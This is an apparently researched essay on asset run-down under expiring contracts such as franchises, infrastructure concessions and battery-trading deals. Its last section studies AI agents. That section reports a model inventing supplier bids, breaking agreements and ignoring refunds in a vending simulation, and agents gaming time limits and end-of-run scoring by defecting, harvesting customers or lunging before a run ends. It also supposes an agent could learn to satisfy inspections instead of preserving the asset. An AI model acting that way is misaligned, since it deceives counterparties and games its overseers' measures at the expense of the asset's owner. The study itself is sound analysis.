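A franchisee with several outlets rarely has all his contracts end at once. Suppose he has five, with 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 years left, and each earns an extra $50,000 a year. That future extra profit is worth about $1.37 million today, while cheating at all five would gain him $500,000. He therefore has good reason not to cheat if the franchisor can act against every outlet when it catches him at one. If it can act only against the outlet whose contract is about to expire, he risks losing only $48,000 and any chance of renewal there. If all five contracts end on the same day, his owning more outlets gives the franchisor no extra protection.

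A franchisee with several neighbouring outlets has a further reason not to cut back, because a customer who has a bad meal at one may stay away from the others. Lafontaine and Raynaud cite evidence from Texas that fast-food franchisors tend to give franchisees with several restaurants ones that are close together. They also report that contracts for opening several outlets are more common in businesses with few repeat customers, where a single outlet has the least to lose from bad service. Franchisors may have other reasons for these arrangements, such as cheaper supervision, and neither finding shows how franchisees behave as their contracts run out.

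## Which contract terms prevent run-down, and what do they cost?

A hotel chain can demand a renovation before it renews a franchise, but a city taking back a bridge for good has no renewal to offer, so it depends on what the contract requires of the bridge's condition and on any money it can still withhold. Recent contracts include stricter terms, but few of them have expired, so much of the case for each term rests on reasoning rather than observed results.

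### Condition standards and early inspections

The most basic term sets the condition the asset must be in at handback. A vague phrase such as "satisfactory condition" can lead to disputes like those over PFI buildings. Newer contracts therefore set measurable limits, such as the depth of ruts in a road or the number of years before a part will need replacing. Inspectors check the asset well before expiry, ideally with both sides present so that neither can easily reject the findings.

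*Preparing for PPP contract expiry* (EPEC, 2021) passes on Scottish advice to survey the asset at least five years before the contract ends. EPEC is a European Investment Bank advisory centre on public-private partnerships (PPPs), which include PFI contracts. Five years before the end, the company still has income to pay for repairs and, usually, lenders to answer to. The authority pays for the survey, and often for lawyers and engineers to interpret it.

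*Case Studies of Handback Experience with Public-Private Partnerships* (Cui and Ham, 2017) examined three handbacks for the US Federal Highway Administration, which had no expired highway partnerships of its own to study. The only one with detailed standards was Highway 4, a 70-kilometre motorway in Finland that a private company built and ran for 15 years. The contract required the road to match other Finnish motorways of the same age, and set limits for ruts, drainage, lighting and signs. Inspections began three years before expiry. According to EPEC, they revealed defects, which the company repaired before it left in 2012.

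This is the most direct evidence that standards and inspections lead to repairs, though the company might have done some of the work anyway. The task was also fairly easy, since European engineers typically design highways to last 40 years and this one was only 15 years old.

The other two contracts had almost no handback standards. At Dublin's East-Link toll bridge, three people from the city council sat on the company's board and could see maintenance budgets and inspection reports throughout the term. An inspection after the handback in 2016 found only minor defects. The contract for Sydney's M4 tollway required a "satisfactory condition" without defining it, so the state and the company set up a joint committee in 2008 to agree on the details. After the handback in 2010, inspectors found a defect in one bridge, but the faulty parts were older than the concession. The company's majority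 owner, Transurban, held other Australian concessions and wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

Cui and Ham count all three handbacks as successes. They chose the projects partly because information was available in English, relied heavily on interviews with people involved, and did not compare the assets with similar ones under a permanent owner. Many other projects they considered had ended early or received extensions, and those may have gone less well. Two of the three handbacks succeeded without standards, so the cases are stronger evidence for open books and a company's reputation than for any particular clause.

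A company can also neglect the asset for years and still pass the final inspection. *Maintenance Incentives in Highway Concession Contracts* (Gonçalves and Gomes, 2007) models a company that receives a road in nearly new condition and must return it in the same state. In the model's solution, the company lets the road deteriorate for the first half of the term and restores it in the second, and a longer term makes the road worse throughout.

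That solution appears to be wrong. The model assumes that each extra unit of maintenance in a period costs less than the one before, and under that assumption the equation gives the least profitable level of effort at each moment. Suppose the road loses 10% of its quality a year, the term is ten years, a perfect road earns 0.3 a year in tolls, and the model's cost parameter is 3. The solution's maintenance path then earns the company 0.092, while repairing each year's wear as it occurs earns 0.100.

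Their worry is still reasonable where drivers have no other route, because the company then loses few tolls over a rough surface and can save money by leaving the work until just before the inspection. The remedy is to apply standards during the term as well. Highway 4 had full inspections every two years and major ones every five.

### Reserve accounts

A standard is of little use if the company can ignore it without penalty, so under many contracts the authority withholds part of its payments or requires the company to pay into a reserve account. If the company leaves repairs undone, the authority pays for them from the account, and the company gets back whatever remains. *PPP contract management*, from the G20-founded infrastructure body GI Hub, explains that the company will prefer to do the repairs itself because it can then control the cost.

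The tramway in Zaragoza, Spain, has a reserve of this kind. The city pays the company partly for the quality and availability of the service. According to GI Hub's *Zaragoza Tramway*, the company must deposit 5% of those availability payments each year, starting in the tenth year before handback.

At handback the reserve would hold only about one month of the company's income, before interest. Availability payments make up about 15% of that income, so the company would set aside 0.75% of its income a year. The people GI Hub interviewed expect the share of availability payments to fall to 10%, which would cut the reserve to less than three weeks' income. The reserve is supposed to cover improvements to the trams, and the original ones will be over thirty years old at handback. The 35-year contract dates from 2009, so deposits should begin in about 2034, and it is too early to judge the results.

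Other contracts tie the reserve to the estimated cost of the work. The table uses Cui and Ham's comparison of handback terms.

| Road and contract year | Handback process starts | Money held | Cover after handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway 4, Finland (1997) | 3 years before expiry | Final payments to the company | 2-year warranty |
| WestConnex, Australia (2015) | 3 years before | 40% of estimated renewal cost | 60 business days to report defects |
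| I-4 Ultimate, Florida (2014) | 4 years before | 100% of estimated renewal cost | None |
| I-77, North Carolina (2014) | 5 years before | 110% of estimated renewal cost | None |
| SH 183, Texas (2014) | 5 years before | None | None |

The size of the reserve matters, as the repair from the first section shows. It costs 100 and brings in 20 a year for ten years, so a holder with one year left saves 81 by skipping it. If the grantor can keep a reserve of only 40% of the repair's cost, the holder loses 38 in today's money, less than it saves, and still skips the repair. With a full reserve it would lose 95, so it makes the repair. The 40% reserve is enough with four years left, but not with three.

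Large reserves are expensive. Suppose investors who could earn 10% a year elsewhere have to leave 100 in an account for five years at 2% interest. Even if they do every repair and get back the full 110, it is worth about 69 to them today, so the reserve has cost them 31. Bidders who expect this cost will ask for higher payments or tolls, so the public will bear much of it.

### Bonds and guarantees

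A company can instead provide a bond or letter of credit, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay if the company doesn't do the work. If the fee were 1.5% a year, guaranteeing the same 100 for five years would cost about 6 in today's money. GI Hub also says guarantees are typically cheaper than cash reserves, though a bank that doubts the company may want cash as security, which removes much of the saving.

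The authority needs the guarantee to last beyond expiry, because some defects take time to appear and the company may have closed by then. On Highway 4, the company remained liable for two years for unusually high maintenance costs, and the government made its last payments only after that. The two sides never specified what counted as unusually high, but this caused no dispute because nothing went wrong.

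At I-4 and I-77, the states get no guarantee after handback. If their inspectors miss a fault, taxpayers will probably pay for it. GI Hub suggests that a contract can require the asset to keep meeting the standard for, say, five years after handback. That would give the company a reason to repair faults that inspectors can't see, but investors would have to keep money available for those years, and might blame any later damage on the new operator.

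### Paying for residual value

Rather than threatening to take money from a holder that neglects the asset, the grantor can pay for what the asset is worth at the end. With five years left, the repair costs 100 and brings the holder 86.6, so the holder is short by 13.4. A payment of X at expiry is worth X ÷ 1.05^5 today, which means that the holder needs

X = 13.4 × 1.05^5 ≈ 17

The grantor then receives a repair with five years of use left, worth 86.6 at that date. The grantor is about 69 better off than if it had paid nothing and the holder had skipped the work.

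| Years left when the repair is due | Smallest payment at expiry that makes it worthwhile | Value to the grantor at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 87 |
| 4 | 35 | 102 |
| 3 | 53 | 116 |
| 2 | 69 | 129 |
| 1 | 85 | 142 |

If the grantor promises to pay the full value in the last column, the holder will make the same decision as an owner on every repair, and the grantor does not need to know what each one cost. But the grantor gives up its gain and also pays for repairs the holder would have made anyway.

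The valuation doesn't have to be very accurate in the earlier years. With five years left, the holder will do the repair even if it expects the valuation to be 80% too low, but with one year left it will skip the repair if it expects the valuation to be more than about 40% too low.

The harder problem is telling a repaired asset from a neglected one. If a valuer can't see whether the holder relined a buried pipe, the holder gets the same payment either way and has no reason to do the work. Even when the work is visible, its value depends on how long it will last, how much traffic a road will carry, and whether the grantor will keep the asset. Paying a share of the recorded cost avoids these forecasts but brings back Williamson's objection about accounts. If the grantor refunds half of what the holder spent, a holder that gets a friendly supplier to bill 150 for a job worth 100 collects 75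 instead of 50.

The compensation Acts gave English farm tenants a version of this end-of-term payment. EPEC says that some modern infrastructure contracts, mostly early ones, also include it. Some fix the amount in advance, which gives the holder no reason to maintain the asset because the sum is the same whatever its condition. Others use an independent valuation near expiry, which encourages upkeep only as far as the valuer can judge the asset's condition.

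### Letting the next operator in early

An incoming operator has a strong reason to look for defects in the asset because it will inherit them. GI Hub recommends including the incoming operator in discussions about the asset's condition before handback, particularly when the authority is withholding money from the outgoing company. Recent contracts also require the outgoing company to train public employees, leave spare parts and tools, and make its staff available to answer questions after it has left.

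To arrange an overlap, the authority has to choose the next operator earlier and may pay two teams for a while. It also has to give all bidders access to the site and its records, or the current operator will have an advantage in the tender. Transferring staff can be awkward too, and was the only real difficulty at East-Link. In the European Union, employees often have a right to move to the new operator on largely the same terms.

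The outgoing company can evade an overlap by refusing any access the contract does not require, as Chevron did at Erawan. The incoming operator may exaggerate the defects if it stands to gain from the money withheld, so the authority still needs an independent surveyor. Pertamina's early wells at Mahakam show that an overlap can keep investment going when the next operator pays for it, but they provide little evidence on whether an overlap makes the outgoing company maintain existing assets.

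### Selling the remaining term

A holder that can sell its right has a reason to look after the asset even if it plans to leave before expiry. Suppose a holder has eight years left but wants to leave in three. If it can't sell, the repair is worth only 54.5 to it, so it skips the work. Being able to sell to a buyer who recognises the repair and pays for the remaining five years of benefit raises that value to 129.3, so the holder does the repair.

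A sale can't give anyone a reason to care about what happens after expiry. With five years left, the repair is worth 86.6 to the holder and buyer combined. Near the end of the term, the sales that Klein recommends for franchises, like those under the Ulster custom, prevent run-down only if the buyer can stay on after expiry.

Two of the concessions that Cui and Ham studied changed hands late in their terms. A Dutch investment fund bought East-Link as part of a €50 million package in 2010, five years before expiry, and Transurban became the M4's majority owner in 2007, about three years before handback. Both assets came back in good condition, so a late sale need not lead to neglect, but there is no sign in either case that the sale improved upkeep. A sale could also leave the grantor with a poorer or less careful holder, which is a reason to require the grantor's approval.

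### Contracts that end when revenue reaches a total

Some highway contracts have no fixed end date. *Least-Present-Value-of-Revenue Auctions and Highway Franchising* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2001) proposes an auction in which each company names the total toll revenue it wants, in present value. The lowest bidder wins and keeps the road until it has collected that amount. Ignoring discounting, a company that bids 100 keeps the road for ten years if tolls bring in 10 a year, and for twenty if they bring in 5.

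This protects the company from bad traffic forecasts, which it can do little about. Under a fixed term, a cautious company would want extra revenue for bearing that risk. In one of the paper's middle cases, based on Chilean data, that extra revenue is about a third of the cost of building the road.

But the same protection weakens the incentive to maintain the road. Suppose the 20 a year from the repair is extra tolls from drivers who prefer a smoother surface. With five years left on a fixed term, those tolls are worth 86.6 to the company. Under a revenue-based contract, they only make the company reach its total sooner, so the repair is worth little more than the running costs the company saves by leaving earlier. The incentive is weaker from the first year of the contract, not just near the end. If the repair lowers running costs instead, the company still benefits for as long as it has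 the road.

Engel and colleagues acknowledge the problem of poor upkeep, using potholes as their example, and recommend independent checks with fines. They think the problem is manageable for highways because road surfaces are cheap to measure, but it limits the use of such contracts for other infrastructure. Their model leaves out maintenance costs and wear, so it can't show how much of the saving from lower risk would be lost through poorer upkeep.

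Engel, Fischer and colleagues report in *Financing PPP Projects with PVR Contracts* (2019) that Chile used present-value-of-revenue (PVR) contracts for 29 of the 63 road and airport partnerships it awarded between 1993 and 2017. They say the contracts have worked well, but their argument is mainly about whether lenders will finance them. They recommend the contracts only where the government can specify and enforce service quality.

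The arrangement also makes it simple to buy the road back early. The government pays the winning bid minus the revenue collected so far and the running costs the company no longer has to bear. It could therefore take over before the last few years without arguing about future traffic. But the basic price is the same for a well-kept road and a neglected one, so the government would need a separate way to deduct the cost of overdue repairs.

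### Longer terms

If a holder stops making a certain repair five years before expiry, the neglect covers a third of a 15-year term but only a sixth of a 30-year one. A longer term also gives the holder time to recover the cost of more durable work. Having one company build a road and maintain it for decades can save a lot of money. *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2021) puts the saving from continuous maintenance at 10% to 32% of a highway's initial cost. This rough figure partly assumes that neglecting a road and then rebuilding it costs about three times as much as maintaining it. It also depends on the government enforcing the quality standard.

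A longer term postpones the last years without removing them, and it makes the public wait longer for another auction. In the model of Quérou and colleagues, it can also weaken the threat of non-renewal when the holder gains from bad conduct every year. Standards can also go out of date during a long term. The M4's maintenance rules still reflected 1990 practice when the road was handed back twenty years later. Cui and Ham think Highway 4's short term helped its handback because its standards had less time to go out of date, but a 15-year contract may end before the company has to do any of the most expensive renewals.

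Unlike a long contract offered at the start, an extension near the end is negotiated with a company that has no competitors, so the government may pay too much. An extension granted regardless of the asset's condition also rewards good and bad upkeep equally.

### Unseen defects and empty companies

All these terms are weaker for parts of the asset that nobody checks. Write m for the chance that inspectors find a skipped repair, and R for the money the grantor can then keep. With n years left, the holder does the repair if

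m × R ÷ 1.05^n ≥ the holder's saving from skipping it

With one year left and a reserve of 100, the holder will do the work only if inspectors have at least an 85% chance of finding that it was skipped. That is realistic for a rutted surface. If they would find a blocked underground drain only 30% of the time, the reserve would have to be 283 to make the holder clear it, and investors would charge for tying up that money. It may be cheaper to improve the inspection, for instance by sending a camera through the drain.

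A project company may also have few assets apart from the contract. Suppose it expects another 300 in profit before expiry, and inspectors give it a list of repairs that will cost 400. It does better to walk away. If the grantor already holds a reserve of 150, which the company gets back only after doing the work, leaving costs the company 450, so it has reason to stay. The company must fund the reserve before it receives the list, because it won't start making deposits once it is ready to leave.

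Even a well-designed contract term may not last until the contract expires. The East-Link contract once provided for a contingency fund, but that provision was removed partway through. In *Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic found more than 500 renegotiations of 59 highway contracts in Colombia, Peru and Chile. They argue that a government can get new construction now by promising the company benefits that later governments will have to provide, such as a longer contract or a lower quality standard. Most of these renegotiations probably had nothing to do with handback, but a government could trade away a maintenance standard in the same way.

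In 2010, Chile made concession contracts harder to renegotiate by requiring an independent panel to review large renegotiations and making companies auction major additional works. After these changes and the earlier switch to revenue-based contracts, the amounts renegotiated, as a share of the initial investment, fell by more than 90%, according to Engel and colleagues' 2021 study.

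## How would an AI-managed asset fare under fixed-tenure control?

When an AI system runs an asset, the money saved by skipping a repair still goes to a person or a firm, and the arrangement determines which one.

| Arrangement | Who gains from skipped upkeep | Who pays for it later |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with an expiring right uses AI to run the asset | The firm | The grantor or the next holder |
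| An owner hires a company's AI to run the asset for a fixed term | The company, if its fee depends on revenue or profit during the term | The owner |
| An owner keeps the asset and replaces the AI system on a schedule | Nobody, though the outgoing system may get a better score | The owner |

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The company then gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at a café in Stockholm. If Luna left a leak unrepaired, Andon Labs would save the cost of the repair and the landlord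 might inherit the damage, depending on the lease. The shop opened in April 2026, so the last months of the lease are still far off.

Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's employees and then lost track of it, for reasons unrelated to expiry. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before the lab's staff prompted Luna to look for the policy. A maintenance schedule could lapse in the same way, and a landlord might mistake the result for deliberate neglect.

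An owner who replaces the AI every two years still owns the roof when the next system takes over, so skipping a repair only postpones the owner's costs. The danger is that an owner who scores the system on profit from those two years gives it the same objective as a departing tenant. The logging crews in Terengganu, who were paid by volume, had similarly mismatched incentives.

### Why a program uses up what it does not value

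Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours the actions that bring in more. Suppose it runs an asset for T periods and earns r₁ in the first, r₂ in the second, and so on. With a discount factor of d, it tries to maximise

r₁ + d × r₂ + … + d^(T−1) × r_T

This sum leaves out everything after period T, so a battery that still works the next day scores no better than one that has failed. The program will therefore use up any remaining battery life that earns even a little before the end, for the same reason that the holder skips the repair.

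*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small example. A program starts in a safe state, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump and earn 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 at every later step. A program that can see how much time is left learns to stay until the last step and then jump, because the run ends before it incurs any penalty. A program that can't see the time left does best by never jumping.

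The remedy is to add a terminal value, which is the program's version of residual value:

r₁ + d × r₂ + … + d^(T−1) × r_T + d^T × V

Here V is the value of the asset in the condition the program leaves it in. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 at every step forever is worth −100. Jumping at the last step is then worth 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, so the program stays where it is. V has to depend on the asset's condition, because adding the same amount for a sound battery and a ruined one would not change the program's choice.

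Pardo and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated one-legged robot whose reward grew with the distance it travelled. In runs of 300 steps, a robot given the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the end, though it would have fallen if the run had continued. The researchers then changed the training so that when a run ended only because time was up, the program added its own estimate of the value of the robot's final state. After training in runs of 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps.

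Hiding the end date is a weaker remedy. It prevents the last-minute jump, but the program may still place no value on what happens after the run. The program may also infer the date, since, as Pardo and colleagues point out, observations such as the distance travelled can reveal how much time has passed.

A terminal value also has to be estimated well. The robot could learn the value of being upright because it had often been upright mid-run. A program trained in three-year runs on new batteries would have no data on ten-year-old ones. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state when short runs can't cover every situation. For batteries, that would mean training on cells of different ages.

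*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the time limit also affected how often an untrained program reached its goal by chance, and therefore how well it eventually learned. The paper recommends treating the limit as a setting to adjust. An owner could therefore train a program in runs much shorter than the contract, as long as the program assigns a proper value to the state at the end of each run.

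### Grid batteries and trading software

Grid batteries already combine automated decisions, fixed-term contracts and an asset that wears out. They store electricity when it is cheap and release it when it is expensive. Many owners leave the trading to specialist companies, which use software to decide when to charge. These companies often work under contracts of a few years and take a share of the revenue. Each cycle wears the cells a little, and the owner keeps the worn cells when the contract ends.

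Suppose a cycle earns 30 but lowers the battery's future value by 45. An operator whose fee is 10% of revenue gains 3 by running it. If the contract subtracts that loss from revenue before calculating the fee, the operator loses 1.5. The second column of figures shows a cycle that an owner would want to run.

| | Cycle that earns 30 | Cycle that earns 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Future value lost to wear | 45 | 45 |
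| Combined gain to owner and operator | −15 | 15 |
| Operator's fee at 10% of revenue | 3 | 6 |
| Operator's fee at 10% of revenue minus wear | −1.5 | 1.5 |

If the operator is charged for wear, it runs the battery only when doing so is worthwhile overall. Without the charge, it runs both cycles, and the owner loses 18 on the first after paying the fee. The problem exists from the first day of the contract because the operator never bears the cost of wear.

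Some traders rent the whole battery under a tolling agreement, paying the owner a fixed amount and keeping the revenue. They then hold an expiring right, and would gain 30 from the first cycle instead of 3.

Contracts more often limit the number of cycles than charge for each one. American tolling agreements typically allow about 365 full cycles a year, or one a day. A cap is easy to check, and it makes the trader save cycles for the hours with the best prices. But unused cycles are worth nothing to the trader when the contract ends. If an operator on a 10% fee has 20 cycles left, and each would earn 30, running them all earns the operator 60 and costs the owner 360. Car leases that give no refund for unused miles have the same flaw.

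Warranties set limits too. Tesla's warranty for the Powerwall 2, a home battery that some electricity companies pool for trading, guarantees 70% of the original capacity after ten years. If the battery is used for anything other than storing the home's own solar power or providing backup, the warranty covers only the first 37.8 megawatt-hours of output. That is about 2,800 full cycles of the 13.5-kilowatt-hour battery, or one every 31 hours for ten years.

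Figgener and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-year field measurements of home storage systems*, tracked lithium-ion home batteries in Germany for up to eight years. The batteries lost an average of two to three percentage points of usable capacity a year. At that rate they would retain 70% to 80% of their capacity after ten years, though grid batteries are cooled and used differently. A warranty guaranteeing 70% capacity would therefore do little to deter an operator from wearing a battery down to 71% when gentler use would have left it at 80%.

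A battery's wear is easier to measure than to attribute, because cells age even when idle, and faster when hot or at a high state of charge. A fair wear charge should cover only the wear that a cycle adds. If the two sides estimate the cost of that wear at 25 when it is really 45, the software will run cycles that earn 30 and report a profit on each. No published study seems to compare battery wear by the time left on the operator's contract, so there is no direct evidence that traders work batteries harder near the end.

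### Games with a known last round

Most newer AI agents are language models, which follow written instructions and do not necessarily learn by running the same asset thousands of times. Theory therefore can't settle whether they behave differently as an end date approaches.

Researchers have tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting in the last round resembles skipping a repair just before handback, because in both cases the other side can no longer retaliate.

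Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 and other models play ten-round games. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. This result is about retaliation rather than the final round, but the researchers also note that defecting can be the best choice when players know how many rounds there will be.

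*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how often 25 models cooperated in each of ten rounds when told in advance how many rounds they would play. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine, and then fell to zero. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

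The drop in Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation is hard to explain except as a response to the end of the game. Claude's decline is more ambiguous because much of it could be retaliation. The leading models played against fixed strategies, some of which defect regardless, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the last round. The leading models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

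The drop may not occur when the models don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The players could also exchange messages, which may have helped sustain cooperation, so the comparison with Affonso's results does not isolate the effect of announcing the end.

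### Shared fisheries

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation closer to the problem of over-extraction. Several language-model agents share a fish stock, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Each month they decide how much to take, then talk to one another. The resource regrows unless they take too much, in which case it collapses. In the original tests, even the best model sustained the resource for the full run less than 54% of the time.

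Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes, month after month. In the last month of a simulation run, they could each take 20 tonnes without losing any later catch.

GovSim's usual results do not show whether agents take more as the end of a run approaches. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used groups of three or five agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or LLaMA-3.3-70B, in runs of at most 12 months. It reported survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-use. Each of these summarises a whole run, so a last-month grab would be hard to tell apart from slightly heavier fishing throughout. Agents that don't know the run ends after 12 months would also have no reason to take more near the end.

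Piatti and colleagues found that agents managed the resource better if the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the prompt as a warning that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink "next month". This gives an agent that counts only its own catch a good reason to hold back in earlier months, but not in the final month.

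### Simulated businesses scored on closing cash

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run and found that the models' performance often deteriorated over long periods. Andon Labs' later version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. An agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Under the instructions, only its closing bank balance counts, not "unrealized potential profits".

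Under this scoring, unsold stock is worth nothing at the end. An agent that understands the rules should stop reordering in the last weeks and let the shelves empty, whereas an owner who meant to keep trading would want them full at the start of the next year. The agent would not be at fault, because its instructions reward emptying the shelves.

Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs says the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, which suggests they did not stop working near the end, but it does not say how much stock they left. In a chart from a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 late in the year. We can't tell from a bank balance whether GPT-5.5 sold off its stock or just found better products.

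The scoring may also encourage agents to avoid other costs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An unpaid refund damages the business's reputation much as skipped maintenance damages a building. TechRepublic does not say whether Claude Opus 5 did these things more often towards the end of the year.

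The closest evidence on final-period behaviour comes from a simulated software company. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave 16 models three attempts each, starting with $1 million, and graded them on the cash they held after 500 days. The models could spend money on advertising, product development, customer support and computing capacity, and much of this spending paid off only weeks later. Three models finished their best run with more cash than they started with.

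| Model | Closing cash in best run | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | Kept a fairly small customer base into the final week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | Wound down to zero by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | Fell to zero in the middle of the run |

The score doesn't reflect how little a company with no customers is worth to its next manager. Chen and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as turning to "harvesting" after its early growth. This looks like end-of-term run-down, but an owner with no end date might also have decided that keeping the customers cost too much, because competitors in the simulation keep raising customers' expectations. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left with 80 days to go, which is early for a plan timed to the deadline.

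Even Claude Fable 5, which kept its customers, planned to cut spending in the last weeks. Its cash forecast on day 469 reduced weekly operations spending from 35,000 to 28,000 for two weeks, then to 14,000 and finally to 7,000. This spending pays for support and helps prevent outages. The final week may be short, because day 500 falls partway through it, but that doesn't explain the earlier cuts. In the forecast's central case, 85% of the customers whose bills fell due would stay, so planned spending fell much faster than the customer base.

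This is what one would expect when a right is about to expire, but it is one plan from one run. The company's cash grew by only about $43,000 from then until the end, so there may have been little future profit to protect. Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting balance. They compared cash in that version, not the company's condition at the end.

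None of these experiments tests upkeep before a handover. Researchers could test it by giving an agent a machine that wears out, then passing the machine to a second agent. They would vary whether the first agent knows the handover date and whether it is scored on the machine's final condition. If upkeep dropped only when the agent knew the date and was not scored on the machine's condition, the expiring right would be the likely cause.

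### Which field lessons might carry over

Applying the field evidence to AI operators is inference for now. The most hopeful difference is that an owner can write the AI's objective. A landlord can't make a tenant care about next year's soil, but a battery's owner can tell the software to count each unit of wear as a cost. This helps an owner who runs the software, or one who hires an operator and can check its settings. It does little to help a grantor whose concession holder writes the objective, because a holder that keeps only the profits up to expiry will want the software to maximise those profits.

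Continuous condition records, which many PFI authorities lacked, should help in all three arrangements. A contract could require pumps, boilers or battery cells to send readings directly to the owner from the first day. These readings would support the inspections and residual payments that some contracts already use. They would also allow researchers to compare assets by years remaining, a comparison missing from most of the field studies. But they would not show corrosion in a pipe with no sensor, and an operator that controls the sensors could alter the readings.

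AI may fit maintenance to the end date more closely than people do. Software could reason backward from that date, as Klein described for franchises, whereas many managers probably keep up repairs out of habit or pride. In the repair example, software that redid the calculation every month would stop repairing with about five years and eleven months left, when repairs no longer quite paid for themselves. Assets could then start to run down earlier and more uniformly than they have under human managers.

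An AI may also learn to satisfy the inspection instead of preserving the asset. A battery's measured capacity depends partly on its temperature and how fast it discharges, so software rewarded for the result of one final test could prepare the battery for that test after treating it badly. Random tests throughout the term would make this harder. The owner could also put essential maintenance on a fixed schedule that the AI can't change. In CEO-BENCH, a simple program with fixed rules made $15.8 million, more than any of the language models, so a fixed schedule need not perform worse.

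One AI system may run many assets. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a single agent managing 20 vending machines that share a warehouse, and four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based program. Suppose that one system runs 200 batteries and estimates the wear from each cycle at 25 when it is really 45. If each battery has 100 chances a year to run a cycle that earns 35, the system will run those cycles and lose 10 each time, or 200,000 a year across all the batteries. If 200 people managed the batteries instead, some would probably overestimate the wear and others underestimate it, and the owner could learn from the differences. Under a single system, every battery ages at the same excessive rate, so each may look normal beside the others, although correcting the software once would fix the error for all of them.

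Conditional renewal would still influence the company that supplies the AI, which has future income to lose. It would influence the software only if the company included the value of a new term in the software's objective. A good record may also be a weaker guide to future behavior than it is for a human operator, because the next version of the software can behave differently. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini, the smallest OpenAI model of its generation, cooperated 50% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano, from a later generation, cooperated 1.5% of the time. An owner who renews a contract because the AI treated the asset well would need to know whether the same model will run it next year.
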